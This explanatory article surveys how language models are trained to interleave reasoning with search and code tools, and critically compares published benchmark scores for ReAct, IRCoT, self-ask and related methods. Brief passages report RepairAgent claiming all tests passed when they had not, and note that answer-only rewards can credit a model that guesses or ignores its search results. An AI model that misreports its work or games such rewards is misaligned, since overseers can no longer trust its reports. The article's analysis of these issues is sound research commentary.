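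A thought can help someone notice a mistake even if it doesn't reveal the cause. Someone who reads the altered reasoning about "Baby Shark" can see that setting the volume doesn't play a song. The thoughts are less helpful in the garden hose case, where the mistake was leaving a rule out of the message to the customer. To notice that, a person has to compare the message with the shop's rules.

A reader who looks only at the thoughts could also believe the model is making progress when it isn't. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

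*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem in RepairAgent, a system that used GPT-3.5 to fix software bugs. In one run, RepairAgent wrote at step 5 that its fix had worked and every test had passed, then at step 6 that the earlier fixes had failed and the bug was still there. A reader would need the test results to know which thought was true.

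## How did models come to be trained to reason with tools?

ReAct began as a prompting method, but the paper that introduced it also included a training experiment. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion weights. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of specialized examples, which changes its weights. The researchers trained these models to reproduce 3,000 transcripts in which prompted ReAct had reached the correct answer. For comparison, they did the same with successful outputs from standard prompting, chain of thought and Act (the version of ReAct without thoughts).

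On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of the four methods when the smaller PaLM models were only prompted, but the best after they were trained. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct transcripts beat every prompted method on the 62-billion-parameter model. With the same training, the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

Yao and colleagues think small models did badly with the prompt because it is hard to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. They explain the results after training by arguing that answers and chains of thought teach a model to memorize facts, some of them invented, while search transcripts teach it how to look facts up. Unlike a memorized fact, knowing how to search helps with questions the model has never seen.

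Invented facts could get into the training data even when the final answers were correct. In the ReAct paper's hand check of transcripts with correct answers, 14% of the chains of thought and 6% of the ReAct transcripts contained errors. At those rates, 3,000 chains of thought would include about 420 bad examples, and 3,000 ReAct transcripts about 180.

Training on Act transcripts also worked much better than training on answers or chains of thought, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning to search rather than learning to write thoughts.

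### From copying transcripts to rewarding answers

Yao and colleagues expected more human-written transcripts to be the best way to improve ReAct. Developers instead mostly used transcripts written by models, and then reinforcement learning.

Prompted loops were slow, used many tokens and often broke down on long tasks. Hu and colleagues describe 2023 and 2024 as a period of supervised training, in which models learned to use tools by copying examples. Toolformer inserted tool calls into its own training text, and FireAct trained smaller open models on transcripts like ReAct's. But a model that only copies fixed examples gets little practice exploring or recovering from its own mistakes. With reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts and learns from the results.

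Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied reinforcement learning to search. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Each attempt at a question goes as follows:

1. The program gives the model the question and a short instruction. The model must reason whenever it receives new information, may search as often as it wants, and must put its queries and its answer between special markers. There are no worked examples of searching.
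2. The model generates text until it completes a query or an answer.
3. If it has written a query, the program retrieves three passages from Wikipedia, inserts them into the text and lets the model continue. If it has written neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
4. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches the limit on actions.
5. The program compares the answer with the reference. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Neither searching nor good reasoning earns anything by itself.
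6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in failed ones.

In the last step, the algorithm maximizes this quantity:

J = (1/N) Σ min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

The sum runs over the N tokens that the model itself wrote. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt went than expected. ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio close to 1 so no single update changes the model too much. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

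Jin and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for estimating the advantage, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in five is correct, the average reward is 0.2, so the correct attempt is 0.8 above average and each wrong one is 0.2 below. GRPO also scales these differences by how much the rewards vary. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

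The sum leaves out the retrieved passages, which is called masking. Without masking, a correct answer would also make the model more likely to write the words of whatever Wikipedia passages it had received, when it only needs to request and read them. In the ReAct experiment, Yao and colleagues did not use masking and trained their models to reproduce whole transcripts, including the observations.

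### How much did the training help?

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with other methods on seven question sets, using the same retriever and the same collection. These are the exact match scores for the 7-billion model:

| Method | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 18.3 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Chain of thought | 9.2 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| One search | 29.9 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
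| IRCoT | 13.3 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 without masking | 32.5 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 did best on all seven datasets, five of which it had not trained on. But the scores of the prompted methods look too low. IRCoT did much worse than a single search on HotpotQA, although its developers found the opposite with several models. Chain of thought scored only half as high as answering directly. The untrained model may often have given a correct answer in the wrong form, which exact match counts as an error. Training on exact match teaches a model to write short answers in the expected form, so part of Search-R1's lead probably comes from how it writes answers rather than from searching.

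The comparison with reinforcement learning without search is fairer because both models learned from the same questions. Search-R1 scored 15.5 points higher on average, which is good evidence that it used its searches well. However, the table has no model that received the same training with only one search per question. Comparing Search-R1 with such a model would show how much of the gain comes from learning when and what to search for, and how much from having passages to read.

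The results also varied with the setup. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in four ways, starting from either a base model or an assistant and using either PPO or GRPO. The average scores ranged from 35.0 to 43.1, and the table shows the best. Masking added 8.8 points, but switching from GRPO to PPO with the same base model added nearly as much, 8.1 points. Masking has a clear rationale and helped on every question set, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

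Small models gained less. The best 3-billion-parameter model in the main comparison averaged 32.5, against 27.0 with a single search. Another version, trained from the base model, scored 4.9 on MuSiQue and 8.8 on Bamboogle, almost the same as with a single search (4.7 and 8.0). It may have learned little more than to search once and read the results.

The 7-billion-parameter model searched more as training went on, even though it was not directly rewarded for searching. For the first 100 steps, its outputs became shorter as it dropped filler words. Then they became longer as it searched more, and its reward rose sharply. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a similar method that uses GRPO and also needs no examples of reasoning for the model to copy.

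### What a reward for the answer leaves out

A reward for the final answer does not depend on how the model reached it. Search-R1 would have given the full reward to the ReAct run that picked the right board game without finding out anything about either game. A model can also earn the reward by recalling the answer and ignoring its search results.

Newer training methods try to deal with this. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the approach used by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. To make search tasks, MiniMax starts with a question and repeatedly rewrites it to obscure the names it depends on, until the question is hard enough to separate strong search agents from weak ones. This creates bridge entities automatically. Stronger models then attempt the tasks, and MiniMax keeps a transcript only if the answer is based on evidence the model retrieved.

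M2 first learns by copying transcripts that pass checks like this one, much as the smaller PaLM models did, and then continues with reinforcement learning. A single attempt can involve thousands of actions, so a reward at the end gives little information about which of them helped. MiniMax therefore combines three rewards at each step:

reward = α × process + β × speed + performance

The performance term rewards success at the task. The process term penalizes faults such as badly formed tool calls and rewards well-structured reasoning. The speed term rewards attempts that finish sooner, for example by running several tool calls at once. α and β set the weights of the process and speed terms.

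In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) train models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. They instead reward each step according to how much the text of its code overlaps with the code in a reference solution. They don't score the thought, so the model can reason in any way that leads to similar code. A drawback is that a correct but unusual program gets a low reward.

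The training examples in DeepTool also include deliberate failures. In 10% of code steps, the program either corrupts the model's code or returns a false error message, and the rest of the transcript shows how to recover.

### Interleaved thinking

Developers now call the alternation of reasoning and tool use interleaved thinking. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines it as a sequence of reasoning (r), actions (a) and observations (o):

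(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

This is ReAct's loop of thought, action and observation. The main difference is that M2 learned the pattern in training and doesn't need worked examples. MiniMax contrasts this loop with two alternatives. In one, the model does all its reasoning before its first action, so it can't adapt its plan to what it finds. In the other, the model reasons before every action, but the program deletes each piece of reasoning before the next begins.

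In symbols, if Hₜ is the record that the model receives at step t, the two ways of building the next record are:

- **Reasoning kept:** Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ
- **Reasoning deleted:** Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

ReAct always kept the model's thoughts in its context. If the program had deleted the opening plan in the Colorado orogeny example, the model would have had to work it out again from the question, its search and the result. This is easy in a task with five steps but harder in one with hundreds, where the model may have ruled out many possibilities in reasoning it can no longer read.

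Applications often deleted a model's reasoning by accident. Newer models return their reasoning separately from their answers and tool calls, so an application has to send it back with the next request. MiniMax (2025) complained in November that many applications using M2 failed to do this. It said that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send reasoning back, and that Anthropic's interface did, but many developers didn't use the feature with models other than Claude. MiniMax's head of engineering, quoted by MacStories, credited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with introducing interleaved thinking in May 2025.

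### Does it help to keep earlier reasoning?

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports consistent gains from keeping the reasoning but gives no figures. MiniMax had published some in its post of November 2025:

| Test | Type of task | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning kept | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
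| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |

The model reasons before acting in both columns, so the table shows only how much old reasoning helps, not whether reasoning helps at all. The gain is smallest on software, although the later report names software engineering as an area of particularly large gains. The gain may be small because the code and test results already record most of what the model has done.

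He and colleagues also found gains on all seven of their mathematics and science tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The competition has 30 problems and the model attempted each one eight times, so the gain is about 10 more correct answers in 240 attempts. That result alone would be weak evidence, but gains on all seven tests make luck a less likely explanation.

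The reason deletion hurts is less clear. M2 learned from transcripts that kept the earlier reasoning, so a transcript without it is unlike anything in its training. Some of the 23-point drop on Tau² may come from this mismatch and not from the loss of useful reasoning. A fairer test would train one model with the reasoning kept and another with it deleted, then run each the way it was trained. Under either explanation, anyone using M2 as it is would do better to keep the reasoning.

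Even MiniMax doesn't always keep all the reasoning for the whole of a long search, only for stretches of it. In the search tests in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the program drops all the model's replies and all the tool results once the record fills more than 30% of the available context, so that the search can continue.

### Why access to a tool is not enough

A model that reasons well doesn't automatically use a tool well, or at all. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Python tool to two Qwen3 thinking models, which had learned to write long chains of thought, and tested them on difficult mathematics problems. Over 400 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 tool calls per problem and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 0.00.

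The models hardly used the tool, but their accuracy still fell, from 54.3% to 50.3% and from 66.0% to 58.0%. Having the tool available must therefore have disturbed their reasoning in some way. A version of the larger model without long reasoning called the tool 1.38 times per problem, and its accuracy fell even more, from 51.3% to 39.5%.

In one example, a model used a tool without benefiting from it. The 30-billion-parameter thinking model reasoned through a counting problem in text and got 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then made its only tool call, running code that repeated the same mistaken assumption and rounded the result down. It answered 75, but the correct answer was 88.

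Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning alone may not teach a model to use tools. They trained a Qwen3 thinking model on difficult problems with a code tool, and its tool calls fell to zero even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already produces, and a model that rarely calls a tool makes few successful calls to reward.

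These findings concern code, not search. Yu and colleagues note that thinking models do use search engines when a question requires knowledge they lack.

### Copy first, then reward

Both groups found that reinforcement learning works better if the model is first trained to copy examples of tool use. Yu and colleagues used about 3,000 transcripts, as many as in the ReAct experiment, and the thinking model then kept using its tool. But it performed no better than an ordinary assistant model with the same training, apparently because it also had to unlearn its habit of solving everything in text.

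The type of transcript matters a great deal. Some earlier training sets took finished chains of thought and replaced certain steps with tool calls. Yu and colleagues compared one of these with transcripts of a model actually using a tool from start to finish. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 for a Qwen3 assistant model with 4 billion weights:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tool | 47.4% |
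| Tool, without further training | 16.3% |
| Tool, after copying edited chains of thought | 3.7% |
| Tool, after copying real transcripts | 29.8% |
| Tool, after real transcripts and reinforcement learning | 70.0% |

After training on edited chains of thought, the model did worse than it had with no training. Edited chains show what a tool call looks like, but not how a model decides to make one or what it does when the call fails. The edited chains and the real transcripts came from different sources, so other differences between them may also have contributed. Even after training on real transcripts, the model scored well below its score without the tool, and only reinforcement learning raised it above that score.

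Cheng and colleagues found that the copying stage can be misleading. Early in this stage, their 30-billion-parameter model called the tool much more often but became less accurate, because it had learned the form of a tool call but not how to use one. Later, the calls became useful and accuracy rose. Eventually, the model began to copy irrelevant habits, such as the length of the other model's answers. Reinforcement learning worked when it started from the middle of the copying stage, but collapsed when it started from the early or late part.

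Training on tool use can also damage a model's ability to work without a tool. After the 4-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate only transcripts with tool calls, its accuracy without the tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs it could not run, invented their outputs and reasoned from those. ReAct's program prevented this error by stopping the model before each observation. Adding some transcripts without tools to the training set raised accuracy without the tool to 49.0%.

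With the full training, both models finally benefited from having the tool:

| Model | Before training, without → with tool | After training, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 thinking model, 4 billion weights | 54.3% → 50.3% | 58.5% → 71.3% |
| Qwen3 thinking model, 30 billion weights | 66.0% → 58.0% | 71.0% → 82.5% |

During reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues encouraged tool use by relying on problems so hard that reasoning in text alone would often fail. They gave no reward for calling the tool.

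### What remains of the prompted methods

The program around the model has hardly changed since ReAct. Thoughts, actions and observations still alternate, but models now go through far more of them. ReAct allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, while Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 128 tool calls per problem.

Trained systems mostly do without hand-written examples and fixed rules for queries. Search-R1 doesn't have to search for an exact page name, a follow-up question or its own last sentence, because training on the results shapes how it words its queries. Some trained systems keep part of the older structure. Thinker, for example, splits a question into sub-questions, as self-ask does.

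Prompted ReAct depended heavily on examples that resembled the task, and a trained model may depend similarly on its training tasks. MiniMax therefore varies the surrounding software and tool layout while collecting transcripts, so that M2 doesn't learn to work with only one arrangement.

Prompts have also become a way to produce training data. In the ReAct experiment, a prompted model wrote the transcripts that the smaller models learned from. MiniMax uses a similar method for software development. It gives a model detailed expert instructions while the model writes transcripts, then removes parts of those instructions before training M2 on the transcripts. M2 learns to follow the removed instructions without being given them.

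Verify-and-edit requires a check of each sentence, and these training methods have no close equivalent. A trained search agent can check a claim at any point, but nothing outside the model forces it to.

Prompting is still the quickest way to connect a model to a new tool, because it needs no training data and no change to the weights. Hu and colleagues recommend it for prototypes and new tools, and expect finished products to combine it with both kinds of training.

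## Can the published scores of these methods be compared?

Scores from different papers mostly can't be compared. A score depends on the language model, the questions, the search tool, the examples in the prompt and how answers are marked, and researchers introducing a new method usually changed several of these at once. The published comparisons of ReAct with verify-and-edit and with IRCoT both have this problem. When two later groups reran several methods with the same model and retriever, some of the published gaps shrank or reversed.

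### A gain "3.8 times" as large

*Verify-and-Edit* reports a "3.8x accuracy improvement" on HotpotQA compared with similar methods that use retrieval. The figure is a ratio of gains over self-consistency, not of accuracies. Verify-and-edit with Google scored 37.7, which is 6.5 points above its self-consistency baseline. The better of ReAct's two combinations with self-consistency scored 35.1, which is 1.7 points above its own baseline, and 6.5 / 1.7 = 3.8.

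The two gains come from very different experiments:

| | Verify-and-edit | ReAct with self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A version of GPT-3 | PaLM |
| Questions | A deliberately hard subset of HotpotQA | The ordinary mix of HotpotQA questions |
| Search tool | Google | Wikipedia pages, by exact name |
| Chains per vote | 5 | 21 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that they had no access to PaLM and that the question sets differ, which is partly why they compare gains rather than scores. This is better than comparing raw scores, but a gain also depends on the baseline, which here depends heavily on the number of chains used for voting. Voting with 21 chains raised PaLM's score from 29.4 to 33.4, while voting with 5 chains lowered GPT-3's score from 31.8 to 31.2. ReAct therefore had to improve on a baseline that had already gained four points from voting.

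Other reasonable ways to calculate the ratio give very different results:

| Verify-and-edit's gain | Gain from combining ReAct with voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (Google, compared with voting) | 1.7 (ReAct first, compared with voting) | 3.8 |
| 4.5 (Wikipedia, compared with voting) | 1.7 (ReAct first, compared with voting) | 2.6 |
| 6.5 (Google, compared with voting) | 0.8 (voting first, compared with voting) | 8.1 |
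| 5.9 (Google, compared with one chain) | 5.7 (ReAct first, compared with one chain) | 1.0 |

The combination that votes first is closest in design to verify-and-edit, since both look things up only when the chains disagree. Verify-and-edit looks eight times as good when compared with that combination, but the methods look equal when both are measured from a single chain of thought.

The order reverses on FEVER, where verify-and-edit gained 1.9 points over voting and the best ReAct combination gained 4.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that FEVER suits their method less because its claims need less reasoning, and they add that ReAct's prompts are longer and cost more. Their explanation may be right, but the models, claims and number of chains differ here too, so this comparison is no more reliable than the one on HotpotQA.

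### How much of the gain could be luck?

Even within one paper, a gain on a small test can be due to chance. Verify-and-edit scored 35.7% with Wikipedia, a gain of 4.5 points. With 250 questions, that score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the scores with and without the method came from separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.0² + 2.9²), or about 4.2 points, barely less than the gain. The gain with Google would be about one and a half times its standard error, also short of the usual threshold of two.

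The number of questions is uncertain, though. The appendix to *Verify-and-Edit* gives it as 250, the size of the set Ye and Durrett created. Each question would then be worth 0.4 points, so two scores couldn't be 0.3 points apart. But the paper reports 35.7 with Wikipedia and 36.0 with DrQA, and four of its seven exact match scores are impossible for a set of that size.

All seven scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 308. For example, 96 correct answers is 31.2%, 110 is 35.7% and 116 is 37.7%. No other total below 400 fits every score. The HotpotQA scores quoted earlier from Chain-of-Knowledge, the successor to verify-and-edit, also fit 308, and most of them don't fit 250. Ye and Durrett's percentages for explanations on this set fit 250. Most likely, the later experiments used a slightly larger version of the set and the appendix describes the original one.

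With 308 questions, the standard error of one score is 2.7 points instead of 3.0, and the gain with Google is 20 questions instead of 16. Neither change affects the conclusion much.

A paired test would be much more informative. The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different questions, but self-consistency and verify-and-edit answered the same ones. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the number that only the new method gets right, c the number that only the old one gets right and n the total, then

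gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

Verify-and-edit leaves about 60% of answers unchanged, so most questions drop out. With Wikipedia, it got 14 more questions right out of 308, but this net figure could arise in different ways:

- **It corrected 14 answers and spoiled none.** The standard error is 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 8,000 tests.
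- **It corrected 34 and spoiled 20.** The standard error is 2.4 points, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

The paper's scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is closer to the truth. Editing probably made some right answers wrong, since CRITIC lost 4.4 points on HotpotQA by changing answers that were already right. Publishing b and c alongside each score would take one extra line in a table.

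A paired test can't rescue the comparison with ReAct, because the two methods answered different questions.

### IRCoT's lead over ReAct and self-ask

The IRCoT paper includes a table of the best published scores for several prompted methods. These are the exact match scores for four of them, with the differences that Trivedi and colleagues list in an appendix:

| Method | Model | Where it searched | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue, two-hop |
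|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, then self-consistency | PaLM | Wikipedia, by page name | 35.1 | – | – |
| RECITE | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | Nowhere | 37.1 | – | – |
| Self-ask | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | Google | – | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| IRCoT | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | A fixed collection for each test set | 49.3 | 57.7 | 34.2 |

IRCoT leads by 14 to 19 points on every test set it shares with ReAct or self-ask. Trivedi and colleagues write that these "aren't head-to-head" comparisons and that a fair scientific comparison is difficult, because the systems use different models and sources and the papers test different random samples of questions. They still describe the result as a new state of the art by a large margin.

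The RECITE row suggests that the language model accounts for some of the lead. RECITE has the model write out relevant passages from memory before it answers, without looking anything up. It used the same version of GPT-3 as IRCoT and scored 2 points more than ReAct's best combination.

The searchable text also favored IRCoT over self-ask. The collections that Trivedi and colleagues built for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue include the paragraphs that came with the test questions, so they are certain to contain the facts needed to answer them. MuSiQue's collection is also about 38 times smaller than HotpotQA's. Self-ask had to find the same facts through Google. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between IRCoT and a single search, since both used the same collection.

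The amount of preparation differed too. Trivedi and colleagues tuned IRCoT's settings on 100 questions per test set and put as many worked examples from sets of 15 into the prompt as would fit. Yao and colleagues used six examples on HotpotQA and didn't tune them. Trivedi and colleagues also repeated each test with three sets of examples. With GPT-3, the F1 scores for IRCoT and a single search had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.3 points across these sets. Most papers in this literature use only one set, so a difference of a point or two between their methods could come from the choice of examples.

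Decomposed prompting (DecomP) is a better comparison for IRCoT because it used the same version of GPT-3 and the same kind of word-matching search. It splits a question into sub-questions and passes them to separate prompts. An early version had an F1 score of 59.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 68.0 for IRCoT. By May 2023 a newer version had scored 70.8, which was 11.5 points higher than the early version and a bigger difference than the original gap between the two methods. IRCoT stayed ahead of the newer version on HotpotQA (60.7 against 53.5) and MuSiQue (36.5 against 30.9). Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the predictable structure of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions helped DecomP there.

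### One model, one retriever and the same example questions

Shao and colleagues reran ReAct and self-ask alongside their own method, ITER-RETGEN. Every method used the same version of GPT-3, the same three example questions, and the same retriever, which returned five paragraphs per query. The tests used 500 questions from each dataset except Bamboogle, which has only 125. For the judged accuracy, a second copy of the same GPT-3 model decided whether each answer was correct.

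| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, judged | Bamboogle, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 21.9 | 36.8 | 44.8 | 28.0 |
| Chain of thought, no search | 30.0 | 44.1 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Direct answer, one search | 31.6 | 44.7 | 53.3 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought, one search | 39.2 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 44.7 | 61.1 | 40.3 |
| Self-ask | 36.8 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 54.8 |
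| ITER-RETGEN, two rounds | 44.1 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 59.2 |

Whether ReAct beats a direct answer after one search depends on the measure. On HotpotQA, it scores 6.7 points lower on exact match, the same on F1 and 7.8 points higher on judged accuracy.

One search followed by a chain of thought is the more demanding baseline, because it includes written reasoning, as ReAct and self-ask do. On judged accuracy, this baseline beat ReAct on all six of the paper's test sets, although the gap on MuSiQue was only 0.2 points. Self-ask beat the baseline by more than a point on only two sets, MuSiQue (4.8 points) and the fact-checking set FEVEROUS (3.7 points). Some of the benefit that papers credit to alternating reasoning with searches may therefore come simply from using both.

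Searching again seems to help when the method uses the results well. A second round raised ITER-RETGEN's judged accuracy on HotpotQA from 65.5 to 71.2. IRCoT gained about 7 points of F1 over a single search on the same dataset, with a different model and retriever from ITER-RETGEN's.

On Bamboogle, chain of thought without search beat both ReAct and self-ask, partly because the retriever often missed the answer. In ITER-RETGEN's first round, the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer for only 21% of questions, rising to about 36% in later rounds. The model had evidently learned many facts that the search didn't find.

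Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so small differences between these scores could be due to chance. ReAct's deficit of about 20 points is too large for that. Self-ask lost about 20 answers that chain of thought had got right and gained 14, but a paired test shows that chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The three example questions also seem to come from the test, because Bamboogle has no other questions and the researchers tested all 125. This could add at most 2.4 points to a score, and every method had the same advantage.

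### How fair was the rerun to ReAct?

Shao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they acknowledge that their model may not suit all the prompting styles equally well. Unlike the original, their version of ReAct has no lookup action and uses self-ask's format of follow-up questions and intermediate answers, so the model can't write free-form thoughts.

The original format might have scored higher on exact match. In the appendix to the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues report 30.8 on 500 HotpotQA questions with a slightly older version of GPT-3 and a deliberately weak search tool. The rerun used a newer model and a proper retriever but scored only 24.9. The questions weren't the same 500, so part of the gap could be chance.

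The choice of model also changed the order. Shao and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with two of Meta's open Llama 2 models, again using GPT-3 as the judge:

| Method | GPT-3 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 50.0 | 43.0 | 55.2 |
| Direct answer, one search | 53.3 | 51.8 | 58.6 |
| Chain of thought, one search | 65.5 | 53.8 | 64.4 |
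| ReAct | 61.1 | 36.0 | 42.6 |
| Self-ask | 64.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
| ITER-RETGEN, two rounds | 71.2 | 57.8 | 67.8 |

ReAct's lead over a direct answer with one search did not hold with the two Llama models. With both, ReAct scored 16 points lower than the direct answer with one search, and also lower than answering from memory. ITER-RETGEN came first every time, but the researchers had invented it and knew best how to prompt it. Their comparison between ReAct and self-ask is easier to trust because they had no stake in either. Self-ask beat ReAct with all three models, by 4 to 16 points.

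### Exact match or a model judge?

On HotpotQA, judged accuracy was 22 to 36 points higher than exact match for the methods that used search. The gap was widest for ReAct, probably because its answers were more often worded differently from the reference answers.

One question in the test is which country Jan Baptist van Rensselaer's father came from, and the reference answer is "Dutch". "Netherlands" is a better answer, but exact match scores it zero. In a Bamboogle example, the reference answer for the date Russia's first prime minister took office is "1905-11-06 00:00:00". Exact match accepts only that string, though nobody would write the date that way in an answer.

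To check the judge, Shao and colleagues sampled 80 ITER-RETGEN answers on which it disagreed with exact match, 20 from each of four question sets. The judge had marked 79 of them right and exact match had marked those wrong. By the researchers' own reading, the judge was correct on 78 of the 80, and on 79 of 80 in the same check on self-ask.

An error rate of 2 in 80 would change ITER-RETGEN's HotpotQA score by less than a point. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, which would change the score by two or three points. The check also left out answers that both measures marked wrong, some of which may have been right. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers, so it might be biased toward its own phrasing. That would raise all the scores in the GPT-3 rerun, but it wouldn't obviously favor any one method.

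Yao and colleagues labelled transcripts by hand for the ReAct paper and found that 28% of the chain-of-thought answers that failed exact match were correct but worded differently. The rerun, by a different group with a different language model, gave nearly the same figure using a model as the judge. Chain of thought without search scored 30.0 on exact match and 50.0 with the judge, so the judge accepted 20 of every 70 failures, or 29%.

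For ReAct, however, the results don't agree. People accepted 29% of its failures in the original experiment, while the judge accepted 48% in the rerun. This may be because the rerun's prompt led to longer answers, or because the judge was too generous to them. The researchers didn't include ReAct's answers in their check, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The ranking of the better methods also depends on the measure. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, self-ask beat two rounds of ITER-RETGEN on exact match, 37.3 to 34.9, but lost on judged accuracy, 55.9 to 58.1. Both gaps are small for a test of 500 questions. When the two measures conflict on short answers, judged accuracy seems the better guide, because exact match partly measures whether a model has picked up the expected wording from the examples.

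### When the reference answer is wrong

A judge can accept different wording, but it checks an answer against the reference rather than the facts. If the reference is out of date, both measures penalize the correct answer.

Yao and colleagues found a HotpotQA question with an outdated reference answer. The question is about the size of a hotel that had grown since the question was written. Standard prompting and chain of thought hallucinated wrong numbers, and Act found none. Only ReAct found the current figure, which doesn't match the reference answer.

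Outdated reference answers affect some experiments more than others. HotpotQA's questions come from a copy of Wikipedia made in October 2017. The original ReAct searched the live site about five years later, so it could lose points for giving an answer that had changed since 2017. Shao and colleagues' rerun did not have this problem because it searched the 2017 copy.

MuSiQue has similar problems, judging by the three questions that Shao and colleagues use as examples in their prompts. One asks who led the city where *The Killing of a Sacred Deer* was filmed, and the reference answer is John Cranley, who left office as mayor of Cincinnati in January 2022. Another asks when the publisher of *In Cold Blood* was formed. The reference answer is 2001, but Random House published the book in the 1960s, so the prompt gives the model a false answer as correct. Three questions are far too few to estimate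 how often this happens, but a method that searches well will sometimes lose points on questions like these, even with a better judge.

### A second rerun with newer models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Tree of Reviews*, repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and added IRCoT. They used the same retriever as the first rerun, with three examples per method and 500 questions per set. Methods that search repeatedly were limited to three rounds. They were also promoting their own method, which explores several lines of search as branches of a tree and reviews each retrieved paragraph separately.

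These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column gives the share of the necessary paragraphs that each method found on HotpotQA, counting at most 15 paragraphs.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | MuSiQue, exact match | Paragraphs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 40.6 | 38.4 | 25.9 | – |
| Chain of thought, no search | 39.6 | 42.2 | 24.0 | – |
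| Direct answer, one search | 40.2 | 32.6 | 26.2 | 44.3% |
| Chain of thought, one search | 39.6 | 36.6 | 22.8 | 44.3% |
| ReAct | 34.8 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 51.3% |
| Self-ask | 39.1 | 41.1 | 28.8 | 52.9% |
| IRCoT | 42.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 53.3% |
| ITER-RETGEN | 46.2 | 39.8 | 31.4 | 60.5% |
| Tree of Reviews | 49.2 | 51.0 | 30.9 | 73.8% |

In the table of published scores, IRCoT led self-ask by 17.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19 on two-hop MuSiQue questions. That lead disappears in the rerun with a shared model and retriever, where self-ask is ahead by 1.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 on the full MuSiQue set, which amounts to a tie. The rerun gave IRCoT fewer examples and rounds than its own paper did, so it may understate IRCoT's performance. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, IRCoT beat self-ask on all three sets, by 11 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

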